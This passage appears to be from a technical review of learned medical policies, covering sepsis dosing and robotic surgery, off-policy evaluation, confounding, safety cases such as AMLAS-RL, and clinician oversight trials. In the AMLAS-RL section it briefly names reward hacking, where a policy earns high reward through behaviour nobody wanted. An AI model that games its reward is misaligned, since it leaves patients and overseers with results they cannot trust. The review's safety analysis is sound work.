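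Verification showed that three of the 300 policies trained with a ceiling on average contact with the colon wall obeyed all four rules for every image in the specified range. None of the 300 trained without the ceiling did. Yet both training methods achieved a 100% success rate in reaching the end of every virtual colon. As with SRT-H, completing the task revealed very little about individual steps. In one policy trained without the ceiling, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, turned a safe choice into a forbidden one, and an ordinary test run could easily miss that image.

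Choosing three policies out of 300 after a few test runs might only select the lucky ones. Choosing them by proof is sound because a proof covers every image in its range, but this proof is about brightness, and fluid or a polyp could alter the link between brightness and distance. It also doesn't cover images in which the brightest row falls between 0.6 and 0.8. The rules don't prevent the camera from touching the wall either. The camera moves forward at a constant 3 mm/s and the policy can only steer, so it couldn't stop the camera even when stopping was the safe choice.

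Larger policies are much harder to verify. The colonoscopy policy has 16 inputs and the kidney policy has eight, whereas a single colour image at the resolution Yee and colleagues use contains about 184,000 values. For policies like SRT-H, which work directly from several cameras, filtering the movements is currently more practical than verifying the policy.

### Learned policies in live animals and people

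Robots have operated on live animals for some years, mostly with hand-designed planning. Yee and colleagues cite STAR, which joined tissue in live animals using engineered planners and markers, and a separate project in which policies trained in simulation did supporting tasks in a live animal: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. Neither project used a learned policy to cut with electrical energy.

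In the rabbit study, from September 2026, a surgeon removed the appendix from each of four live rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. These operations gave 849 usable demonstrations. The policy then operated on four other rabbits under a surgeon's supervision, with the electrical cutting instrument active, and completed three of the four operations.

The surgeon also told the robot when to start each phase, such as lifting or cutting, because the vision model meant to do this failed with the endoscope used in the operations. In SRT-H, the high-level policy makes these choices, and it chose 97% of next steps correctly on the laboratory bench. The two systems use different models, but the task that looked most reliable on the bench was one that a person had to take over in a living animal.

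Yee and colleagues chose their policy by running each of 31 designs 16 times in a simulator and counting unsafe behaviour separately from completed stages. A run ended as a failure if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point, which happens when the policy pushes too hard on tissue. This rule limits force only indirectly and loosely. Replacing the network that processes the camera image reduced unsafe behaviour about tenfold, so errors in processing the image probably caused some of the dangerous movements.

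Other recent work was also done outside living bodies. In *EndoRSI* (October 2026), a policy successfully steered an endoscope in all 21 attempts on three *ex vivo* windpipes. An experienced operator and a novice achieved the same result by remote control. *SutureBot* (2025) describes completing a full suturing sequence autonomously as unsolved, and the tasks in SRT-H as requiring less dexterity than suturing.

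None of these studies included a human patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a January 2026 review, reports that most commercial surgical robots are still at Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy.

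## What records, simulators and laboratory trials can show

The case for a learned policy usually rests on past records, simulated patients and laboratory tests. Zhao's September 2026 review arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward make clinical sense? | Review by clinicians and others affected |
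| 2. Identification | Can the records answer the question at all? | Checks for rare treatments, missing data and hidden reasons for doctors' choices |
| 3. Estimation | Does the policy have better predicted outcomes than current care? | Several estimates, each with its uncertainty |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results by subgroup, under other rewards and in bad cases |
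| 5. Prospective study | Does the policy help in real care? | Silent trials, then controlled use |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does it go on helping? | Monitoring and repeated checks |

Zhao says that the higher rungs depend on the lower ones, though strictly speaking a randomised trial would give a valid answer even if the records were useless. The lower rungs help people decide whether it is acceptable to expose patients to the policy. Most published treatment policies have reached only the third or fourth rung.

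### Weighting the records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from data that a different policy produced, in this case the doctors' own decisions. *Importance weighting* does this by counting some patients more than others. Each patient's weight is

w = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the dose the patient received in state sₜ, π_e is the probability that the new policy would give that dose, and π_b is the probability that doctors would. The estimated value is the average of each patient's weight times her total reward.

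Suppose a patient received three doses, all of which the policy recommends, and doctors choose those doses 50%, 80% and 50% of the time for patients in her state at each step. Doctors would give all three doses in only one case out of five, so her weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 5, and she stands in for five patients. If any of her doses had differed from the policy's, her weight would be zero.

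The estimate is right on average if three conditions hold. Doctors must sometimes give each dose the policy would give, the analyst must know how likely doctors were to give each dose, and the state must include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

Even then, the method needs enough patients whose doses match the policy's, and few do when treatment is long. If a policy agrees with doctors 70% of the time, the share of 18-step courses that match throughout is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%. In a test set of 2,160 patients, that is three or four people. With four matching patients, estimated survival is 100% if all of them live and roughly 75% if one dies. At 90% agreement, 15% of courses match throughout.

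Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues encountered this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They fitted a policy with 750 patient groups, like the AI Clinician's, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. These patients' records averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for patients overall, so the estimate described unusually short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

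The patients who match also carry unequal weights. A common measure of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. For four patients with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 20, it is 23² / 403, or about 1.3, so the survival of the patient with weight 20 nearly determines the result.

Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the possible range of rewards but introduces some bias in small samples. The AI Clinician's designers used this version. They also avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. If the 24 other actions share that 1% equally, each mismatch makes a patient's weight roughly 2,400 times smaller than a match would, before allowing for the doctors' probabilities. Few patients therefore have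 enough weight to affect the estimate much.

### Predicting outcomes with a fitted model

Researchers can use the patients whom weighting discards by fitting a model of how patients respond to each dose and then running the policy on virtual patients. Each run starts from a recorded first state. The program applies the dose the policy chooses and draws the next state from the model, repeating these two steps until the virtual patient dies or recovers. The policy's estimated value is the average reward over many runs.

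These estimates vary much less from sample to sample, but they require the model to be right about the states and doses that the policy chooses, including those that doctors rarely chose. Picking the highest-rated doses also inflates the estimate. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. With their discounting and the average stay of 52 hours, a policy that saved every patient would score about 50. To reach 70, it would also have to cut the average stay to less than 24 hours.

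*Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches by correcting the model's prediction with its weighted errors on real patients. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. In the same experiment, the learned policy scored higher than the doctors on a doubly robust estimate, but not on one that used only weights. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate and treating disagreement between them as a finding. Estimates can agree and still be wrong, because all these methods assume that the state includes every important influence on treatment and outcome.

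### Confounding by severity

Because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, a drug can look harmful if the state doesn't record how sick each patient is. The table shows 1,000 invented patients whom a policy places in the same state.

| Survivors | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients | 96 of 160 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Less ill patients | 76 of 80 (95%) | 648 of 720 (90%) |
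| All patients | 172 of 240 (72%) | 668 of 760 (88%) |

The drug helps both groups, but an algorithm given only the bottom row would withhold it from everyone. A million more records of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty in its estimate without correcting the error.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found this bias while fitting a policy to 21,189 intensive-care stays. When they grouped patients by their raw measurements, patients with and without septic shock often ended up in the same state, although doctors treated them very differently. They then grouped patients by the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, which made the doses within each state more alike.

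That correction works only for differences that appear in the records. A doctor may also act on how a patient looks or on something a relative mentions. Liu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by refitting the policy to random resamples of the patients, and they acknowledge that this method can't detect bias in the original data. They also point out that doctors with information the policy lacks may get better outcomes than it would, even though their decisions have a lower estimated value.

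The bias is most dangerous in the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an approach doctors had hardly ever tried. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes that chance adds to the problem because the estimates for rare treatments are noisy.

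### The AI Clinician's results and its critics

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the AI Clinician's treatments were, on average, reliably worth more than the doctors'. They tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units outside the Boston hospital that supplied its training data. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Wighton wrote in an Imperial College London news item, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system had learned from about 100,000 patients. It had learned from fewer than 14,000 admissions, and most of the others were used only to test it.

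The test on outside records is a strength because those records played no part in choosing the policy. The team had picked it from 500 candidates because its estimate held up best on Boston records, a procedure that favours lucky estimates.

However, the size of the advantage is hard to believe. With the AI Clinician's discounting, a patient who is certain to survive has a value of about 87 if her record has 14 steps, the average in the Boston data. A value of 84.5 would then mean that fewer than 2% of patients die, but 16.4% of the patients in the outside test died in hospital. If the estimate is based mainly on shorter records, it implies a higher death rate but describes patients who were less ill than most.

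Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model, a policy that never gave fluid or vasopressor had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the weighting bases this policy's estimate only on patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

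The explanation is correct, but it implies that the method can rank a useless policy above doctors. The same kind of selection could still raise the score of a policy that gives more vasopressor if most of the patients whose treatment matches it recovered quickly.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that hard cases drop out of the comparison. When a patient dies after treatment that differs from the policy's, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the policy's score. The reply notes that patients who live after different treatment drop out too. Dropping patients therefore biases the comparison only if those dropped are sicker than the state indicates, or if too few remain. Both are likely in sepsis records, so the criticism is still serious.

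Their attempt to rebuild the policy is weaker evidence. They used 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the model was different and that the example was a single chosen patient, whose own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours. The case shows that a similar design can produce a policy that has a high estimated value but leaves low blood pressure untreated, though not that the AI Clinician does so.

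The critics found a more telling discrepancy between Boston and the other hospitals. In Boston, patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended had nearly twice the mortality, but elsewhere the same shortfall made no apparent difference. This could be because the patients or record-keeping differed, or because the recommended dose isn't especially good.

The 2019 reply argues that the AI Clinician avoids rare treatments, reporting that in 513 of the 750 states it recommends an action that doctors took more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, doctors took the recommended action 5% of the time or less. The 5% threshold is low, because if doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 would receive it at all three.

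Recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices in the analysis. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, fitted a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. There is no clinical reason to prefer one starting point to another, so most of those recommendations can't reflect reliable knowledge about treatment.

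### Lowest mortality where policy and doctor agree

The AI Clinician's other main result was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Researchers usually plot this result as mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. A U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero seems to show that the recommended dose is best.

Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor for anyone. Mortality was 10% among patients who received none, 25% among those who received a moderate dose, and 60% among those who received a high dose. Mortality is lowest among patients whose treatment matched the policy, but this would be true even if the drug saved lives, because doctors gave it to the patients in most danger.

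Gottesman and colleagues tested this by drawing the plot for a learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. All three produced the U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. This is partly because the dose levels are coarse. All but the top level are close to zero on the scale of the plot, so most recommendations look almost the same as no treatment.

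They advised researchers to avoid the method. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's five authors, had signed that advice, which appeared a few months before their own paper used such a plot. The plot has stayed in use. For example, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports lower mortality where doctors' doses were close to the model's.

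### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), a 2025 study, examined when doctors should add vasopressin to norepinephrine. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, it used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. The records came from the University of California San Francisco, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, MIMIC and the multi-hospital database eICU. The learned rule made a decision every hour for up to 120 hours.

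| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at the start | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

Treatment that followed the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio implies a death rate of about 35%, which is about 12% fewer deaths, not 19%.

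External validation, testing a rule in hospitals it wasn't trained on, makes the result less likely to depend on one hospital's habits. It doesn't remove confounding, because doctors in many hospitals may delay vasopressin for the same unrecorded reasons. Patients who start vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose are also usually less ill, and the adjustment may not account for all of that difference.

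The reported effect on kidney treatment also deserves caution. The odds of needing dialysis were 53% lower, with an interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 0.49. With 14,453 people, a simple comparison between two groups of patients could give an interval no narrower than about 0.44 to 0.50. The analysis may have treated each patient's hours as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

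Natalie Achamallah, the critical care doctor who discusses the study in CHEST Physician, says it supports starting vasopressin earlier, as guidelines already suggest, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. The table supports her reading. A rule that gives vasopressin to 87% of patients barely distinguishes between them, and the benefit might come entirely from giving the drug sooner and more often. To show that the algorithm improves on a simple rule, researchers would have to compare it with one, such as "start vasopressin whenever norepinephrine reaches 0.20".

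The review *Transforming sepsis management* calls OVISS a "prospective validation study" in real intensive care units, although the study analysed existing records. To remedy such mistakes, Zhao proposes labelling every study with the highest rung it reached, which for OVISS would be "external validation".

### What simulators leave out

A simulator can test a policy on thousands of virtual patients and create emergencies that are rare in the records, such as a sudden collapse in blood pressure. Designers can investigate any failures, but how well success in the simulator predicts success with real patients depends on the simulator's accuracy.

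The AI Clinician's team checked its model by simulating 2.5 million courses of treatment under the same policy that real doctors had followed. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality, and the simulated courses were about as long as the real ones. This close match shows that the model reproduces care as doctors gave it, which is much easier than predicting the effects of different care.

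Suppose that 1% of patients receive some unusual dose, and the model overestimates their survival by 20 percentage points. Under the doctors' policy, this lowers overall predicted mortality by 0.2 points, too little to notice when predictions from repeated batches vary by about 0.9 points. If a learned policy gave everybody that dose, the error would be the full 20 points. Zhao therefore asks researchers to check a simulator's predictions for the courses of treatment that the new policy would choose. OGSRL's predicted fall in mortality to 1.38% has not yet passed such a test on patients.

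Simulators built from four-hour records also omit what happens within each block. The virtual patient receives every dose on time, but a real patient may wait while a nurse fetches a new syringe, or a doctor may overrule the advice. Surgical simulators omit complications such as smoke from burning tissue, unexpected bleeding or an organ that tears more easily than usual. Adding these effects helps only if designers know how often they occur and how the patient or tissue responds.

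### Statistics of zero failures

Bench trials avoid some of the problems with records because the robot carries out its own policy. Researchers observe the results directly rather than inferring them from somebody else's decisions. However, there are few such trials.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

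p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n. The table shows the results for some of the robot tests described earlier. Failure means an unfinished task for SRT-H and EndoRSI, and entry into a no-go zone for the SSP filter, which is used here with the reinforcement learning policy.

| Test | Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SRT-H on pig gallbladders | 8 | 31% |
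| SSP filter on a physical robot | 10 | 26% |
| EndoRSI in windpipes | 21 | 13% |
| SSP filter in simulation | 480 | 0.6% |
| Number needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs if one of them fails, and fewer if none do.

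The formula assumes that the runs are independent. EndoRSI made its 21 attempts in three windpipes. If success depends mostly on the shape of the windpipe, there were effectively three trials, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results is 63%. SRT-H's 136 steps aren't independent, because one awkward gallbladder can make many steps difficult.

The runs must also resemble the intended use. Three thousand successful runs in a simulator support an upper limit on the failure rate only in that simulator, and the same number on the bench provides little evidence about bleeding. If the team changes the policy after a failure, the earlier runs tested a different policy, so the count should normally start again.

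### Checks by patient subgroup

A good average can hide harm to a small group, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. Clinicians should therefore look separately at results for patients who may respond differently, such as those who are pregnant or have kidney disease or long-standing high blood pressure.

Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, rebuilt the sepsis policy that Jia and colleagues had repaired. They compared its recommendations for 74 patients with pregnancy-related sepsis and 370 other patients of the same sex and similar age. Doctors had given the maternal group slightly less vasopressor, but the policy recommended similar doses for both groups.

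Carey and colleagues suggest that equal treatment may be the safest and fairest choice while doctors disagree about whether maternal sepsis needs different care. But equal doses are equally safe only if both groups respond to them in the same way, which the study did not test because it compared doses, not outcomes. Pregnancy also changes some of the measurements a policy uses. It normally raises white blood cell counts, for example, so a policy could treat a healthy value as a sign of infection. The team tried to find out which measurements most affected the policy's decisions, but the results varied so much across ten retrained versions that they judged the method useless here.

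The paper acknowledges that 74 patients are too few for strong conclusions. About 30% of them died, and a sample of that size can estimate the death rate only to within about 10 percentage points. Importance weighting would not work, because with 70% agreement at each of 18 steps, the expected number of patients who match at every step is 0.12.

Researchers can at least report results by subgroup where their data allow. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gives its policy's estimated advantage over doctors both overall and by case complexity. Each subgroup's result needs its own uncertainty interval, because a small group may show no visible difference even when the policy puts it at a large disadvantage.

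Testing more groups of patients raises the chance of a false alarm. If a policy is equally safe in 20 groups and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The clinicians should name the most important groups before anyone sees the results, and treat an unexpected alarm in another group as a reason to collect more data. When a group is too small to test and its physiology differs in ways that affect how the drug works, the designers can exclude it from the policy's approved use until they have better evidence.

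## The safety case and the clinician's check

A *safety case* is a written argument that combines evidence, such as survival estimates, counts of dose jumps and bench trials, to show that a system is acceptably safe. It divides a top claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each of the smallest. In the UK, developers of nuclear, rail and defence systems have to produce one.

The top claim covers only one use in one setting. If a hospital wanted a policy to advise doctors on patients like the hypothetical 70 kg woman, the argument might begin like this:

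- *Top claim:* the policy is acceptably safe for advising this hospital's intensive-care doctors on norepinephrine doses for adults with septic shock.
- *Supporting claim:* it rarely recommends a dangerous change in dose. *Evidence:* counts of dose changes for patients kept out of training.
- *Supporting claim:* doctors stop most of the dangerous recommendations that remain. *Evidence:* tests with doctors in realistic conditions.
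- *Supporting claim:* the pump delivers the dose that the doctor orders. *Evidence:* engineering tests.

This argument wouldn't justify connecting the policy directly to the pump, because no doctor would then be there to stop a bad dose. Setting out the claims separately makes such limits easier to see and lets a critic challenge the argument one step at a time. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with a diamond under any claim that nobody has supported yet.

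### The stages of AMLAS

In AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, the safety argument develops alongside the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends with one part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's emergency braking, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence from the whole AMLAS process.

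1. *Scoping.* Developers describe the system, its setting and the component's role, then decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. The component's share can be smaller if a person or another device provides a check.
2. *Safety requirements.* They turn those requirements into measurable conditions on the model's output. For cancer screening, these could be maximum rates of missed cancers and false alarms, based partly on how well human experts do.
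3. *Data.* They specify what the data must contain and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men.
4. *Model learning.* They build candidate models and test them.
5. *Verification.* Testers check the chosen model against the safety requirements, using data kept out of development.
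6. *Deployment.* Developers install the model in the full system and test the two together.

A failure at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one. If the model fails verification, for example, they may need different data or a more precise requirement.

### One hazard from workflow to argument

Jia and colleagues' 2021 paper on sepsis follows steps similar to those in AMLAS, though it doesn't explicitly adopt the method. It analyzes one hazard in detail, a sudden change in vasopressor dose.

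The team began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor writes down the doses she would give, sees the policy's recommendation, and makes the final decision before a nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their advice first. The team reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how much the policy changes doctors' decisions. They would stop asking doctors to write down their own doses first if the policy proved trustworthy enough.

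Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then looked for ways in which giving a vasopressor could go wrong. They used five prompts: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. This produced six hazards:

- no vasopressor
- an unnecessary vasopressor
- the wrong vasopressor
- a wrong dose
- a delay
- a sudden change between two consecutive doses

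They set aside the "early" prompt because researchers were still studying whether earlier treatment helps. The last hazard on the list is easy to overlook because either dose might be reasonable for some patient.

The team traced each hazard backwards through the workflow to find its causes. One of the 19 causes of a sudden change is that the policy recommends it and the doctor accepts the advice out of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. To control the policy's part in this, the team required it to recommend sudden changes about as rarely as doctors make them. Five lower-level requirements covered the state, reward, loss function, training settings and choice of patients.

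The team reported that the first version of the policy met all five lower-level requirements, yet testing revealed the frequent dose jumps described earlier. Sound design choices are therefore weak evidence of safety until someone tests the policy's behaviour.

The main requirement sets no numerical limit, so the team could decide after the repair that the policy met it. If the team had set a limit beforehand of twice the doctors' rate, the repaired policy would have failed, because 170 test patients had a large jump and the limit would have allowed 120.

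The finished argument rests on six *barriers*, or groups of controls. The table gives the evidence for each and the main doubt that remains.

| Barrier | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | A record of the last dose change and a penalty for jumps | Which of the two worked, if either |
| Evaluation | Jumps for 8% of patients | Almost three times the doctors' rate |
| Patient data | Standard sepsis criteria and corrected outliers | One hospital, with records that end in 2012 |
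| Interpretability | A ranking of the features that influence the policy | Covers whether to give the drug, not how much |
| Clinicians and training | Existing procedures | How often clinicians would stop a jump |
| Infusion pump | Existing alarms | An alarm for a kinked line can't detect a bad order |

The interpretability evidence has little to do with this hazard. The team trained simpler models to imitate the policy and the doctors, then measured how much each feature mattered. The SOFA score ranked highest for both, which is clinically sensible. But the simpler models predicted only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, so a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 µg/kg/min would count as no change. The ranking also describes the policy's behaviour across all patients, so a doctor can't use it to find out why the policy chose a particular dose for one patient.

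Jia and colleagues claim that the six barriers are diverse and effective. But several are ways of improving the model, and these have already failed if it recommends a jump in dose. The doctor can still refuse the dose, and the nurse can question the order. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well doctors and nurses catch such errors, which the paper didn't test.

The paper's argument also does not develop the other five vasopressor hazards or any of the fluid hazards. Jia and colleagues present the analysis as preparation for a pilot study and a randomised trial.

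### Missing hazards and changing practice

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If nobody lists a hazard, no requirement covers it, nobody tests for it, and the safety argument has no marker for the gap. This happened with sudden vasopressor changes in the AI Clinician's 2022 safety study, which followed AMLAS. Safety engineers can reduce the risk of missing a hazard by using prompts and consulting a wider range of experts, but no method can prove that the list of hazards is complete.

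The method doesn't set the acceptable level of risk either. Hawkins and colleagues expect that level to come from regulators, existing systems or people who know the setting.

A safety case can also go out of date. Habli and colleagues point out that a policy changes the environment it works in, which can make the original assumptions false. For example, doctors who agree with a policy's doses for six months may stop working out their own dose first. New drugs and infections change practice too. Habli and colleagues want developers to keep revising the safety case with evidence from real use.

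Jia and colleagues suggest checking whether sepsis mortality changes after a hospital introduces the policy. This would detect the hazard much later than counting large dose changes would. If mortality rose from 20% to 21%, a hospital would need about 25,000 patients before the policy and 25,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

The original guidance was mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that this guidance doesn't directly fit reinforcement learning, and they propose an adapted version, AMLAS-RL.

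Much of the adaptation is needed because a policy's actions affect what happens next. Testers often can't label a single action safe or unsafe, so they have to examine sequences. Developers also have to look for *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Because a policy that learns in a simulator generates its own data, plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the fixed data sets of stage 3. Sepsis policies learn from hospital records, so they would still need the original checks on data.

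The team demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The table compares its requirements with the results of two verification tests.

| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Journeys with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

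The vehicle passed the general test but failed two requirements when it started near an obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that developers should go back to stage 3. The result is a good reason to test difficult situations separately, as a hospital might do with patients whose blood pressure is collapsing.

The passes are less certain than they look. An average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones doesn't mean that every journey stayed below 20, and with 500 journeys, the true success rate could be as low as about 56%. The formula printed for a further mathematical check swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of journeys. The reported results make sense only if the team ran the correct version. But a similar error in a hospital's safety case could lead it to approve a dangerous policy, so someone independent needs to check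 the argument as well as the model.

AMLAS-RL hasn't yet been tested in medicine. The paper mentions automatically replacing unsafe actions with safe ones, but the vehicle didn't have this protection.

### Intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward

Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who count on human oversight must allow for automation bias. Festor and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the most realistic test so far of whether doctors would stop dangerous sepsis advice.

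The 38 doctors, of whom 21 had at least five years' experience in intensive care, worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose fluid and norepinephrine doses for the next hour, saw advice on a screen and then chose again.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves, but told the doctors it came from a system that had done well on past records and had not yet been tested on new patients. They always gave one of the four safe recommendations first, to establish some trust.

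As reported earlier, doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them. About 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would therefore have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives 92%, which also counts doses the doctor didn't stop but wanted a second opinion on. A senior colleague would probably have rejected those doses, but the experiment didn't test this.

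The abstract then compares the 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, which is unfair because only the 92% includes requests for a second opinion. Doctors made such requests after 36% of safe recommendations, so between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations would have been stopped or referred if counted the same way.

Experience made little difference to how often doctors stopped unsafe advice. The paper gives 79% for junior doctors and 83% for senior ones, but these can't both be right if the overall rate is 83%. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% versus 28%). With those requests included, the two groups were nearly equal, at 94% and 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some systems only when they can reach a senior colleague.

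The nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had meant to stop. That is 5% of the 38 doctors, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

Eye-tracking worked for 19 doctors, who looked at the advice screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe. This suggests that they noticed something wrong. But they didn't look significantly more at the explanations on the screen, or go back to the chart, monitor or mannequin to investigate. They had already examined the patient, so they may not have needed to.

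A doctor can reject a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. The team measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full acceptance). A doctor who planned to give 0.10 µg/kg/min, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.18 would score 0.2. Scores didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

Unsafe advice was further from what doctors had planned, so a similar score could mean a larger change in dose. The average vasopressor dose changed by 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and by 0.01 µg/kg/min after safe advice. For the 70 kg patient, a change of 0.08 µg/kg/min is 5.6 µg/min, or 80% of the 7 µg/min she started on. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would probably limit the harm.

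### From the simulation to the ward

The 83% figure could be too high for ordinary practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors knew researchers were watching. One recommendation in three was unsafe, whereas the AI Clinician made one of the four listed hazardous choices about 2% of the time. Doctors who rarely see a bad recommendation may check less carefully. But in practice, a doctor can watch how the patient responds and correct a dose later, which the experiment didn't allow.

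If the simulated rates did hold on a real ward, and 2% of recommendations were unsafe, 1,000 recommendations would turn out like this:

| | Stopped | Not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |

Only about one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. Some of the other stops would do no harm, because the doctor's own dose would be just as good. But if the policy's safe advice is better than usual care, doctors would reject nearly a third of its benefit.

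The same stopping rate gives a rough estimate for the sepsis safety case. If each of the 170 test patients faced one large jump and doctors stopped 83% of the jumps, about 29 patients would still receive one. The doctors' check would stop most of the jumps, but not enough to support a claim that they almost never reach a patient.

### The 2023 prescribing experiment

Two years earlier, the same research group had tested whether advice changes doctors' doses. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, 86 doctors each prescribed for 16 patients, with the first four as practice. They saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the range of doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with an explanation. The table shows how far, on average, the doses chosen with each addition differed from those chosen with the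 data alone.

| Addition | Fluid (mL/hour) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the two AI conditions produced statistically significant differences. The explanation, a list of the five measurements that most closely matched the patient's group, had no measurable additional effect. Neither doctors' attitudes to AI nor their opinions of the explanations predicted how closely they followed the AI.

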